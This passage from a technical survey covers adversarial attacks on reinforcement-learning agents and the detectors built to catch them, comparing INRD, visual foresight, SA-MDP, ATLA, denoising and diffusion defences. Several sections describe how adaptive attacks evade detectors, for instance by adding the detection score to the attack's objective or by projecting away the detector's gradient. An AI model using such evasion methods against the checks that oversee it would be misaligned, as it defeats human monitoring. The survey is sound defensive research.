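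This still does not explain why FGSM, which doesn't search for a minimum, is so easy to detect. The size of the perturbation or the policy's confidence in the wrong action may also affect the score.

Second-order INRD's detection rate against Carlini–Wagner attacks averaged about 86% over the seven games. If the false positive rate were 1% and one observation in a hundred were altered, only about 46% of alarms would be correct.

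### Attacks designed to avoid INRD

To test INRD against adaptive attackers, Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen first tried feature matching, which makes the policy's raw outputs resemble those for a clean observation that calls for a different action. They used up to 1,000 PGD steps and a wide range of step sizes. In the six games reported, the odds test detected 0.6% to 1.6% of these attacks, which is roughly its false positive rate. Second-order INRD still detected 86% to 99%.

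A modified Carlini–Wagner attack was more effective. It minimises

$$w\,J_{\text{att}}(x') + \|x'-x\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal L(x'),$$

where $J_{\text{att}}$ is the attack's own loss and $\lambda$ sets how much avoiding detection matters. The score contains the sign of a gradient, which gives a gradient search almost nothing to follow. The researchers therefore used a smooth substitute for the sign when computing the attack's gradients. They also tried removing the sign altogether, but that attack worked much less well. They searched over the learning rate, the required confidence, the number of steps (up to 30,000) and $\lambda$ (from 0.001 to 10).

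The attack on first-order INRD averaged its loss over 50 samples of noise. The table shows the detection rates for ordinary and adaptive Carlini–Wagner attacks, again at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Game | Second-order, static | Second-order, adaptive | First-order, static | First-order, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riverraid | 0.910 | 0.650 | 0.695 | 0.346 |
| RoadRunner | 0.988 | 0.849 | 0.594 | 0.348 |
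| Alien | 0.945 | 0.445 | 0.642 | 0.351 |
| Seaquest | 0.723 | 0.381 | 0.516 | 0.193 |
| Boxing | 0.856 | 0.710 | 0.785 | 0.621 |
| Pong | 0.850 | 0.712 | 0.494 | 0.325 |
| Robotank | 0.713 | 0.657 | 0.119 | 0.097 |

The second-order version's average detection rate fell from about 86% to 63%. In Alien and Seaquest, most adaptive attacks went undetected.

These results cover only settings that reduced the attack's effect by at most 10%. The researchers set this limit because attacks that were harder to detect also changed the agent's action less often. They see this trade-off as a sign of a fundamental conflict between finding an attack and keeping the score low. But an attacker who needs only a few wrong actions might accept a much larger loss of effect, and the results do not show how often INRD would detect such an attack.

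The attack could also be improved by aiming for the clean mean score, for example by penalising $(\mathcal L(x')-\bar{\mathcal L})^2$, because the detector raises an alarm when a score is too far from that mean in either direction. The attack's formula instead pushes the score as low as possible. Careful tuning of $\lambda$ can partly compensate, but one value will not suit every observation.

Early results against adaptive attacks can be misleading, as they were for the odds test. Roth and colleagues tested it against an attacker who averaged the loss over 100 noisy copies of the image, and it detected between 71% and 81% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues later defeated it with feature matching. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) summarises their criticism, which was that the odds test relied on the mistaken belief that a test built for certain attacks will work for all of them. INRD withstood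 feature matching, but a different attack might still defeat it.

A missed attack matters more when the attacker needs to alter only a few observations. In Seaquest, a single adaptive attack escapes detection 62% of the time. If detections were independent, ten in a row would all escape less than 1% of the time. Successive game frames are similar, so the actual probability is probably higher, but a long attack is still easier to catch than a single well-timed one.

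### Untested attacks and comparisons

No independent group seems to have re-tested INRD. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen describe it as the first method for detecting adversarial manipulation in deep reinforcement learning, although Lin and colleagues had published a detector, visual foresight, six years earlier. They compare INRD only with the odds test, a detector designed for image classifiers, so their experiments don't show whether INRD outperforms a detector that uses the order of frames.

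INRD's theory assumes that the attacker searches for a new perturbation at every observation, but some attackers do most of their optimisation in advance. Tekgul and colleagues used universal patterns, which add the same precomputed change to many observations. Training a network to generate perturbations also optimises its weights over many observations. In either case, there is no reason to expect a local minimum at any particular observation, so the curvature argument doesn't apply directly.

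A recent experiment with other detectors suggests that this gap could matter. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested two detectors on 1,000 attacked observations per attack method in Pong, Seaquest and Qbert. The detectors caught significantly fewer attacks from two learned methods, AAT and AdvRL-GAN, than from the others. Detection rates for the same attack also differed between games. Neither detector was INRD, so the results are a reason to test INRD on learned attacks, but they don't show that it would fail.

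Hardening the policy could also affect INRD. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that further training on attacked images greatly reduced the curvature of an image classifier's loss. If the same happens in a policy, clean and attacked observations may have more similar scores, and an engineer would at least need to recalibrate the detector on a new clean run.

After an alarm, INRD does not supply a corrected observation or a safer action. In their survey, Schott and colleagues note that an agent can skip flagged observations if it receives a continuous stream and need not act on each one. A game agent may be able to repeat its last action for a frame, but a walking robot under sustained attack would need some other way to choose its movements.

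## Both kinds of defence tested against the same attacks

Most papers on defending policies test one new method against attacks the researchers chose themselves, so their results are hard to compare. A few studies compare a defence that assumes a particular kind of attacker with one that doesn't. Tekgul and colleagues compared SA-MDP with visual foresight and AD3, and Xiong and colleagues compared ATLA with their own detector and denoiser. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) uses SA-MDP and ATLA to represent the two approaches to robust training. SA-MDP adds a penalty to the training loss, and ATLA trains on attacked episodes.

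### One pattern for every frame

A universal perturbation is a single pattern $r$ that the attacker computes once and then adds to every frame. Tekgul and colleagues search for a pattern that changes the agent's preferred action on at least 95% of a set $D$ of recorded observations:

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s\in D}\mathbf 1\Big[\arg\max_a Q(s+r,a)\neq\arg\max_a Q(s,a)\Big]\ge 0.95,\qquad \|r\|_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

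The term in brackets counts as 1 if the action changes and 0 if it doesn't. The search has four steps:

1. Record every observation in one episode and copy the agent's network.
2. Keep only the critical observations, where the agent's preference among actions is stronger than average.
3. Go through these observations with the current pattern. Whenever the pattern fails to change the action, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that does, add it to the pattern and trim the result to the budget.
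4. Repeat until the pattern reaches 95% or the search runs out of attempts.

For a DQN agent in Pong, computing the perturbation took 36 seconds with UAP-S and 138 seconds with UAP-O, which requires one pattern that works for all four stacked frames. The attacker does this before the game, so speed hardly matters. During play, the attacker has about 16 milliseconds per frame. FGSM takes only 1.3 milliseconds, but the attacker has to rewrite frames that the agent has already stored. OSFW takes 5.3 seconds, so the attacker must freeze the game or wait about a hundred observations before applying the pattern.

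UAP-S cut the score by more than half in every Atari experiment once $\epsilon$ reached 0.004. Random noise within the same $\epsilon$ limits caused no significant drop. Attacks on simulated robots needed a larger $\epsilon$, about 0.2, to work well. They lowered the agent's estimate of its future reward, which doesn't always change its action.

### Visual foresight and SA-MDP in two games

Tekgul and colleagues tested both defences against FGSM and four fixed patterns. The table shows average scores over ten games of Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21. Both defended agents scored 21 when they were not attacked. Every attack reduced the undefended agent's score to −19.8 or lower.

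| Pong: budget $\epsilon$ and defence | FGSM | OSFW | OSFW(U) | UAP-S | UAP-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, visual foresight | 21.0 | −19.7 | −21.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.01, SA-MDP | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 0.02, visual foresight | 21.0 | −19.7 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 5.3 |
| 0.02, SA-MDP | −14.6 | −20.5 | −21.0 | −20.6 | −20.6 |
| 0.05, visual foresight | 21.0 | −20.0 | −21.0 | 7.6 | −14.1 |
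| 0.05, SA-MDP | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −20.6 | −20.6 |

The SA-MDP agent had trained with a perturbation budget $\epsilon$ of 1/255, or about 0.004. It kept all 21 points at two and a half times that budget, where its training guarantees nothing, but lost almost every game at five times. A designer can't simply train for a larger budget, because Tekgul and colleagues report that larger values led to poor performance.

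The performance of visual foresight depended more on the type of attack than on its size. It fully restored the score against FGSM at every budget but was almost useless against OSFW and OSFW(U), possibly because their pattern stays the same from frame to frame. The frames used for prediction would then already contain the pattern, so the predicted frame may mislead the policy in the same way as the real one, leaving little difference to detect. Tekgul and colleagues did not test this explanation.

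In Freeway, the agent guides a chicken across a busy road. The undefended agent scored 34 without an attack and at most 4 with one. When there was no attack, the agent scored 32 with visual foresight and 30 with SA-MDP.

| Freeway: budget $\epsilon$ and defence | FGSM | OSFW | OSFW(U) | UAP-S | UAP-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, visual foresight | 32.6 | 24.1 | 20.9 | 22.9 | 25.8 |
| 0.01, SA-MDP | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
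| 0.02, visual foresight | 32.6 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 24.0 | 25.6 |
| 0.02, SA-MDP | 29.8 | 29.9 | 30.0 | 29.4 | 29.4 |
| 0.05, visual foresight | 32.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 29.0 | 23.9 |
| 0.05, SA-MDP | 21.1 | 20.9 | 21.1 | 21.1 | 21.1 |

At an attack budget of 0.02, the SA-MDP agent collapsed in Pong but lost almost nothing in Freeway. At 0.05, all five attacks left it with nearly the same Freeway score, which suggests that it had switched to one fixed behaviour, such as always moving forward. That would still earn points in Freeway, but a Pong paddle that moves only one way misses most balls. The budget a hardened policy can withstand therefore depends on the game as well as the training.

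If the attacker can pick the most damaging of the five attacks, SA-MDP is the better defence in Freeway at every budget. In Pong it is better at a budget of 0.01, and both defences fail at the two larger budgets.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of prior knowledge of attacks. The SA-MDP agents were ready-made networks that receive a single frame, while visual foresight protected agents that receive four. With a single frame, UAP-S and UAP-O are the same attack, so their scores match. Tekgul and colleagues also set the threshold for visual foresight to give the best detection and recovery, so attack examples influenced the defence, even though its detection score can be computed without them. Finally, the attacks targeted only the policy, which is the whole defence in SA-MDP but not in visual foresight, so an adaptive attacker might do better against visual foresight.

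### Counting losses instead of points

AD3 cannot restore the score, so Tekgul and colleagues compared all three defences by the share of Pong games the agent lost. With AD3, the agent lost no games at budgets of 0.01 and 0.02, because a suspended game did not count as a loss. With SA-MDP, it lost no games at 0.01, but at 0.02 it lost 90% under FGSM and every game under the fixed patterns. With visual foresight, it lost every game under OSFW and OSFW(U), none under FGSM or UAP-S, and 20% to 30% under UAP-O.

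Losing rate favours AD3 because a game that AD3 suspends doesn't count as a loss. Visual foresight also raises alarms, but the researchers didn't let it suspend games. A suspended game doesn't count as a win either, whereas at 0.01 the SA-MDP agent won every game 21 to 0. Losing rate is the right measure if stopping is safe and losing is harmful, but it is little use for judging an agent that has to finish its task.

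### Denoising compared with ATLA

Xiong and colleagues compared their defence with ATLA using the five simulated robots and four attacks from their main test. Each cell below gives the reward without an attack, the average reward over the four attacks, and the lowest reward under any of them.

| Robot | ATLA | Detector and denoiser, TD3 policy | Detector and denoiser, PPO policy |
|---|---|---|---|
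| Hopper | 3,220 / 2,192 / 1,761 | 3,506 / 2,912 / 2,219 | 3,201 / 3,001 / 2,615 |
| Walker2d | 3,819 / 1,988 / 1,430 | 4,712 / 4,411 / 4,005 | 3,980 / 2,414 / 1,393 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,294 / 5,104 / 4,617 | 8,935 / 8,607 / 8,174 | 7,634 / 4,644 / 3,765 |
| Ant | 5,313 / 4,310 / 3,765 | 5,804 / 3,298 / 2,137 | 5,538 / 4,129 / 1,042 |
| Humanoid | 4,108 / 3,311 / 2,719 | 5,438 / 4,786 / 4,042 | 4,429 / 2,999 / 1,695 |

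The detector and denoiser beat ATLA on average reward under attack in six of ten cases and on lowest reward in five. Without an attack, the defended policies kept at least 91% of their original reward. Xiong and colleagues write that ATLA earned less than the defended policies on every task, but on Hopper it narrowly beat the defended PPO policy.

The ten cases contain only five ATLA policies, each compared with a defended TD3 policy and a defended PPO policy. With TD3 policies, the detector and denoiser beat ATLA on four of the five robots by both average and lowest reward. With PPO policies, they won on two robots by average reward and on only one by lowest reward. The PPO comparison is the closer match because ATLA also trains with PPO, and its results favour ATLA. A higher starting reward doesn't fully explain TD3's advantage, because on HalfCheetah the defended TD3 policy also kept a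 larger share of its reward under the worst attack (91%, compared with 73% for ATLA).

The Walker2d comparison may also be unfair to ATLA. Xiong and colleagues doubled Zhang and colleagues' attack budget there, from 0.05 to 0.1, and do not mention retraining ATLA for it. ATLA's lowest reward on Hopper and Ant is almost the same as in the original experiments, but on Walker2d it is 1,430 instead of 3,239. Without Walker2d, each defence does better in half of the comparisons by either measure.

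The comparison also favours the detector and denoiser because the attacks used for the table were not designed to counter them, whereas any attack on an ATLA policy targets the full defence. Taking the lower of the static and adaptive rewards for each attack can correct for this. The counts stay at six and five, although the adaptive attacks may have been weak.

Both defences were trained on attacks, the denoiser on the opposite and Q-function attacks. In six of the ten cases, one of those two attacks did the most damage to the detector and denoiser, so training on an attack didn't guarantee good protection from it.

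### Attacks that change what the frame shows

In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) dropped the limit on pixel changes that SA-MDP assumes. Their attack, SHIFT, replaces the agent's frame with a realistic one that shows a different situation. One version, SHIFT-O, might remove a pedestrian from a driving agent's view. The other, SHIFT-I, shows the agent a consistent but imaginary course of events, such as one in which the car has already passed the crossing.

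The tests covered three policies hardened for a perturbation budget: SA-DQN, which is SA-MDP applied to a DQN, and two later methods, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN. They also covered two defences, DP-DQN and DMBP, that try to recover the true frame with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noisy images into clean ones step by step. The table shows average scores in Pong, Freeway and the driving simulator AirSim when the attacker actively misled the agent at a quarter of the steps. SHIFT-I also has to maintain its deception between those steps.

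| Defence | Pong, SHIFT-O / SHIFT-I | Freeway, SHIFT-O / SHIFT-I | AirSim, SHIFT-O / SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no attack) | 21.0 | 34.1 | 40.3 |
| None | −20.8 / −21.0 | 19.6 / 6.2 | 20.8 / 10.0 |
| SA-DQN | −20.8 / −21.0 | 27.6 / 19.6 | 6.7 / 8.6 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 / −21.0 | 26.8 / 20.8 | 20.7 / 7.5 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.0 / −21.0 | 20.8 / 17.2 | 20.7 / 3.9 |
| DP-DQN | −9.2 / −21.0 | 28.0 / 7.4 | 17.8 / 10.5 |
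| DMBP | −9.8 / −20.2 | 31.0 / 14.6 | 22.8 / 9.4 |

No defence held up in all three tasks. In Pong and Freeway, the diffusion defences did best against SHIFT-O. Under SHIFT-I in Freeway, however, all three hardened policies beat both diffusion defences. DMBP uses recent observations to recover the current frame, so a false but consistent history probably misleads it.

The diffusion defences had looked much stronger against ordinary attacks. In Freeway, DP-DQN scored between 28.5 and 29.4 against four attacks that could change each pixel by up to 15 of 255 grey levels. Its score fell to 21.8 when SHIFT-O attacked at every step, and to 10.6 when SHIFT-I did.

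Sun and colleagues also ran two unsupervised detectors in Freeway. Both measure how much brightness must move, and how far, to turn one frame into the next. One detector raises an alarm when this measure exceeds its median from clean runs by five median absolute deviations for three steps in a row. The other, CUSUM, adds up smaller deviations over time.

The two detectors agreed on all eleven attacks. They caught all four attacks with a budget of 15 grey levels, but only one of the three with a budget of one grey level. They missed both versions of SHIFT, and frames that the attacker had rotated by one degree or moved slightly sideways. SA-MDP trains policies to withstand changes of one grey level, so it might protect against some of the small attacks that these detectors miss, while the detectors catch the large ones. Sun and colleagues did not report a test of SA-MDP and the detectors together.

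Knowing how an attacker makes images may not help either. DIRE, a detector for images made by diffusion models, flagged more than 95% of ordinary diffusion-generated frames in Pong and Freeway, but fewer than 5% of frames from SHIFT, an attack that also uses a diffusion model.

### Detectors facing unfamiliar attacks

No published experiment seems to have trained a supervised and an unsupervised detector for the same policy and tested both on attacks missing from the training data. Eghtesad and colleagues compared a trained detector with one fitted to attack-free traffic in a traffic simulation, but the victims were drivers using a navigation service, not neural-network policies.

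*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* reports much lower detection rates for AAT, a learned attack, than for FGSM. In Pong, the detector EPS-AD, which measures how far observations depart from natural ones, caught 83% of FGSM observations but only 45% of those from AAT. A second detector, which compares how attacks affect different layers of a network, caught 77% and 35%. Repairing the frames was also less effective against AAT. With a diffusion-based repair method, a DQN agent scored 18.7 under FGSM and 5.4 under AAT. The detection rates are given without false positive rates, so they don't show which detector is better.

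The most direct test of supervised and unsupervised detectors on a different attack uses image classifiers. Rojas (2025), in *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection*, trained ten small "student" networks to reproduce the features that a larger "teacher" network computes from clean images. On an attacked image, the students should copy the teacher badly and disagree with one another. The detection score is

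$$s=\frac{e-\mu_e}{\sigma_e}+\frac{v-\mu_v}{\sigma_v},$$

where $e$ is the students' average squared error and $v$ is the variance among their outputs. The means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ come from clean images.

Rojas compared this score with three earlier detectors. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's features lie from the average for its class, adjusting for how widely each feature normally varies. It uses a regression trained on clean images and FGSM attacks to combine the distances from several layers. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025), a paper on unsupervised detection, therefore classes it as supervised. The second detector combines local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) scores from several layers, also using a regression that needs attack examples. The third, ACGAN, learns to tell real images from artificial ones and to classify both, without attack examples.

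The test attack was PGD with 20 steps. Rojas measured the area under the ROC curve up to a false positive rate of 20%. Dividing this area by 0.2 gives the average true positive rate over that range, where guessing would score 10%. These are the results when the attacker could change each pixel by 8 of 255 levels:

| Image collection | Student–teacher | ACGAN | Mahalanobis | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
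| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100% | 6% | 100% | 68% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 92% | 68% | 78% | 34% |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 44% | 78% | 84% | 35% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 12% | not tested | 77% | 27% |

The student–teacher detector beat the Mahalanobis detector on house numbers but did much worse on photographs, and on ImageNet it was barely better than guessing. Rojas suggests that varied photographs make it harder for small students to learn the teacher's behaviour, and that larger students might narrow the gap.

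The Mahalanobis detector was fairly good at detecting an attack it had not trained on, unlike some of the detectors that Metzen and colleagues tested. But PGD is closely related to FGSM, so this is a mild test. When the attack changed from FGSM to PGD, the Mahalanobis detector's average true positive rate fell from 99% to 84% on CIFAR10 but rose from 55% to 77% on ImageNet. The attack's strength also changed, so we can't attribute either difference solely to the attack being unfamiliar.

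The student–teacher detector also used some knowledge of attacks. Rojas trained the students on clean images but used FGSM attacks to choose which version of their weights to keep. In the thesis, Rojas describes this step as useful but not necessary.

Rojas then gave the attacker full knowledge of each detector. The attack used 20 steps and a budget of 0.1, with twelve different weightings of the classifier against the detector. An attack succeeded if it fooled the classifier and passed a detector set to a 10% false positive rate. On MNIST, the attack failed against all four detectors. On SVHN, it succeeded about 20% of the time against the student–teacher detector and almost always against the others. The abstract calls the new detector the only robust one on two image collections, but the results support this only for SVHN. On CIFAR10 and ImageNet, the attack defeated every detector in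 a large share of cases, whether or not the detector had learned from attack examples.

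## Why optimised attacks leave no fixed boundary between clean and adversarial inputs

An attacker chooses changes to an observation for their effect on the policy and the detector, whereas random noise is independent of both. An engineer can therefore calculate in advance how well a detector will catch a given kind of noise, but a detection rate measured on one attack does little to predict the rate on another.

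### Random and aligned perturbations of the same size

Suppose the policy's preference for its best action over the runner-up is a linear score $g\cdot x$, where $x$ lists the $n$ numbers in the observation. A perturbation $\delta$ of $L_2$ length $r$ changes the score by

$$g\cdot\delta = r\,\|g\|_2\cos\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $\delta$ and $g$. An attacker lines $\delta$ up with $g$ and gets the full effect, $r\|g\|_2$. For noise in a random direction, $\cos^2\theta$ averages $1/n$, because the squared cosines with $n$ perpendicular axes add up to 1 and no axis is special. Typical noise therefore moves the score by only $r\|g\|_2/\sqrt n$.

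An Atari observation has 28,224 numbers, the square of 168, so the aligned perturbation moves the score 168 times as far as typical noise of the same length. The chance that random noise has even a tenth of the aligned effect is less than one in $10^{60}$. To match an aligned change of 0.001 per pixel, typical noise would need about 0.168 per pixel, a sixth of the brightness range. Under an $L_\infty$ budget, the ratio between the effects of the best attack and random signs is also 168 if all the weights in $g$ have the same size, and about 134 if they follow a normal distribution.

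Real policies aren't linear, so these ratios are only a guide, but experiments show the same pattern. In Atari tests by Tekgul and colleagues, random noise of up to 0.01 per pixel barely affected the score, while all five computed attacks of that size destroyed the performance of every agent except the PPO agent in Freeway.

### Why noise has known error rates

Suppose a detector predicts each 84 by 84 frame and measures the prediction errors. On clean frames, the errors are independent and normally distributed, with their variance scaled to 1. A faulty sensor adds noise with a variance of 0.1. The average squared error over the 7,056 pixels is then close to 1 for a clean frame and close to 1.1 for a noisy one, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 in both cases. We can calculate, without collecting any noisy frames, that a threshold of 1.05 gives a false alarm on about 0.2% of clean frames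 and misses about 0.3% of noisy ones.

This detector is an example of a likelihood-ratio test, which raises an alarm when

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{noise}}(x)}{p_{\text{clean}}(x)}>\tau .$$

By the Neyman–Pearson theorem, the likelihood-ratio test catches at least as many altered inputs as any other test with the same false positive rate. But the test requires $p_{\text{noise}}$, the distribution of altered inputs, which an adaptive attacker chooses after learning how the detector works.

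In the example, an attacker who knows the prediction errors $e$ can add a perturbation exactly as large as the noise and leave the score unchanged. Since

$$\|e+\delta\|^2=\|e\|^2+2\,e\cdot\delta+\|\delta\|^2 ,$$

it is enough to choose $\delta$ so that $2\,e\cdot\delta=-\|\delta\|^2$. This is one condition on 7,056 numbers. If the prediction errors have nothing to do with the direction that misleads the policy, meeting the condition costs the attacker about 1.3% of the effect on the policy. The threshold of 1.05 still separates clean frames from noisy ones perfectly well, but it tells the attacker which frames to avoid.

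### The detection score as a term in the attack

The same approach works against any detector whose score the attacker can calculate. The attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta)+\lambda\max\{s(x+\delta)-\tau,\,0\}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|\le\epsilon .$$

$L$ is low when the policy takes a harmful action, $s$ is the detection score and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding an alarm. The second term is zero once the score falls to the threshold, so the attacker weakens the attack only as much as needed to avoid detection. Metzen and colleagues used a version of this objective against their own detector, and Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen used one against INRD.

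In *CIVA* (2026), a paper on attacking agents that plan with world models, the extra term is the distance between the altered frame and a plausible clean prediction of it. A learned model of the environment can supply the prediction, so the kind of network that visual foresight uses to detect attacks can also help an attacker to hide them. (As printed, the formula has a minus sign before the agent's expected value, and minimising it would help the agent. The accompanying description makes clear that the value should fall.)

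The extra term makes the attack harder only to the extent that the detection score responds to the same changes that mislead the policy. Let $v$ be the gradient of the detection score and $\varphi$ the angle between $v$ and $g$. For a small perturbation, the attacker can remove the component of $g$ along $v$ and follow what is left. The detection score then stays constant, and the effect on the policy is multiplied by $\sin\varphi$. If the two gradients are unrelated, $\cos\varphi$ is about 1/168 and the reduction is negligible. If $\cos\varphi$ is 0.9, the attacker keeps 44% of the effect and needs a perturbation 2.3 times as long to restore it.

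The search can fail for reasons unrelated to the detector's strength. The score may contain a step with no useful gradient, or the two terms may differ so much in scale that no value of $\lambda$ balances them. Such a failure makes a weak detector look strong, which is one possible explanation for the puzzling adaptive results of Xiong and colleagues.

### Ten detectors on simple and complex images

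Carlini and Wagner carried out the best-known test of this kind in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They attacked ten detectors for image classifiers, drawn from seven papers, with up to three levels of knowledge about each detector, from none (a static attack) to full.

Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, even when the attacker knew nothing about them, largely because the designers had tested them against weak attacks. For example, against the Carlini–Wagner attack, Metzen and colleagues' detector caught only 81% of altered images and wrongly flagged 28% of clean ones.

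An attacker with full knowledge defeated all ten detectors. For five of them, the attack needed no larger perturbation than it did without the detector. Three made the attack slightly harder, and the other two helped only on simple images. The table shows the average $L_2$ length of the perturbation in four cases.

| Detector | Images | Without detector | With detector | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
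| Extra output class for attacks (Grosse and colleagues) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
| Separate classifier on images (Gong and colleagues) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
| Kernel density (Feinman and colleagues) | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 86% |
| Classifier on inner layers (Metzen and colleagues) | CIFAR10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |

Only the kernel-density detector forced changes large enough for people to begin to notice. Even with the 34% increase on CIFAR10, the attacked photographs looked the same as the originals.

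Several detectors that worked on MNIST's handwritten digits failed on CIFAR10's photographs even without an adaptive attacker. On CIFAR10, the kernel-density method gave a higher likelihood to the attacked image than to the original 80% of the time. The detector with an extra output class caught 98.5% of static attacks on MNIST, but on CIFAR10 it had to flag 40% of clean images to catch 70% of attacks.

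A detector can pick up a property of the dataset rather than a property of attacks. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that attacked images differ from clean ones in their last principal components, the directions in which a collection of images varies least. Carlini and Wagner reproduced the finding on MNIST and traced it to the pixels around the edge of each image, which are almost always exactly zero in clean digits and which the attack had changed slightly. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving those pixels alone. The difference vanished on CIFAR10, whose photographs have no such empty border.

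A detector can resist one attack and fail against a later one. Feinman and colleagues' detector switches off parts of the network at random and measures how much the output varies. It caught 60% of attacks when Carlini and Wagner used their usual combined objective. The variation score was on a different scale from the rest of that objective, so they dropped the score and searched instead for an image that many randomly thinned copies of the network would all assign to the class they wanted. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported that the detector was fairly robust.

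Keeping the detector's weights secret gave little protection. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of the extra-class network on separate halves of the data, attacked one, and tested the resulting adversarial inputs on the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, the same rate as on undefended networks, and needed a perturbation only 4% larger.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

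*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that a robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier. This is a more general reason to doubt detectors than the breaking of ten of them, which doesn't prove that another will fail.

Let $f$ be a classifier that can reject an input by outputting $\bot$. It is robust at distance $\epsilon$ for an input $x$ with correct label $y$ if it outputs $y$ on the clean input $x$ and either $y$ or $\bot$ on every altered input within $\epsilon$ of $x$. Requiring the correct label on the clean input rules out a classifier that rejects everything.

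From $f$, Tramèr builds a classifier $h$ that always answers. Given an input $z$, which may be altered, $h$ proceeds as follows:

1. Run $f$ on $z$. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it refuses, search all inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $z$ for some $z'$ on which $f$ does not refuse, and output $f(z')$.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

The claim is that wherever $f$ is robust at distance $\epsilon$, $h$ is correct at distance $\epsilon/2$. To prove it, take an input $x$ for which $f$ is robust and any $z$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$. If $f$ labels $z$, the label must be $y$, because $z$ lies within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If $f$ refuses, the search in step 2 must succeed, because $x$ itself lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $z$ and $f$ labels it. The search may find a different input $z'$, but by the triangle inequality

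$$d(x,z')\le d(x,z)+d(z,z')\le \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon ,$$

so $f$ must label $z'$ as $y$ too. Either way, $h$ outputs $y$.

Conversely, one can turn a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ into a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$ by refusing any input with a differently labelled neighbour within $\epsilon/2$. The option to refuse therefore only doubles the attack budget that a defence can withstand.

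Searching every input within $\epsilon/2$ is infeasible for a deep network, so nobody could run $h$ in practice. Tramèr argues that the proof still matters for real detectors because researchers know of no way to turn extra computation into robustness. The best classifiers already resist attacks on all their training images but fail on new ones, which suggests that a lack of data limits robustness, and $h$ needs no more data than $f$. A detector that implied a far more robust classifier than anyone had built would therefore be a breakthrough, even if the classifier were too slow to use.

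Tramèr used this as a plausibility check on 14 published detectors, comparing the robustness claimed for each with that of the best classifiers at half the distance. 12 of the claims implied a classifier far beyond the state of the art in 2022. One detector's claimed accuracy on CIFAR10 was at least 56% at a distance where the corresponding figure for classifiers was 10%. On MNIST, its claimed robustness covered perturbations larger than the average distance from one digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed perturbations that large could replace a 3 with a real 8, which no detector could flag as unnatural.

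Most of the 14 designers had tested only fixed attacks and concluded that their detectors would also stop other attacks. Passing the check does not guarantee that a detector works. Tramèr and colleagues had already defeated the odds test of Roth and colleagues, one of the two detectors with plausible claims.

The factor of two fits the few results that have mathematical guarantees. On CIFAR10, the best certified classifier reached 39% accuracy for changes of up to 4 grey levels, and a certified detector reached 37% for changes of up to 8. At twice those distances, the figures were 33% for the classifier and 32% for the detector.

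### Applying the reduction to a history of observations

The proof works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so the input can be a history of frames instead of one image. Let the distance between two histories be the largest change to any pixel in any frame, and let the label be the best next action. A detector that is robust at $\epsilon$ on these histories then implies that there is a policy, though possibly a slow one, that chooses the best action at $\epsilon/2$. A history makes both detection and choosing the right action easier. In visual foresight, for example, the stored frames that reveal an altered frame also provide a replacement for it.

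The reduction fits an episode less well in other respects. It counts every missed input as a failure, whereas detecting an attack after twenty frames may be quick enough for a game of Pong. After a few wrong actions, the ball and paddle are also in different places, so the true frames differ from those of an unattacked game by far more than $\epsilon$. The theorem can still be applied at each step, with the true history as the reference, but it then does not account for the cumulative evidence that the game is going oddly.

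The theorem does not cover some attacks. A sticker placed in view, for example, changes one patch of the image, and researchers usually measure this kind of attack by the size of the patch. Two frames with stickers in opposite corners are each one small patch away from the clean frame, but no single small patch turns one into the other. This measure therefore violates the triangle inequality, which the proof requires.

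### A limit for detectors that watch whole episodes

Detectors that analyse an entire episode have a different limit, which depends on how much an attack changes what the agent observes and does. No choice of score or threshold can overcome this limit.

Let $P$ be the probability distribution of clean episodes as the agent experiences them, and $Q$ the distribution under a particular attack. Any detector amounts to a set $A$ of episodes that set off the alarm. Its true positive rate is $Q(A)$ and its false positive rate is $P(A)$, so

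$$\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}=Q(A)-P(A)\le\max_{A'}\{Q(A')-P(A')\}=D_{TV}(P,Q).$$

The right-hand side is the total variation distance. A detector that makes random decisions does no better, because its rates are averages of the rates of detectors that each flag a fixed set of episodes. The best detector flags every episode that is more likely under attack than without one, but the defender would have to know $Q$ to build it.

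Total variation is hard to calculate for long episodes, whereas KL divergence simply adds up from step to step. Pinsker's inequality connects them:

$$D_{TV}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)} .$$

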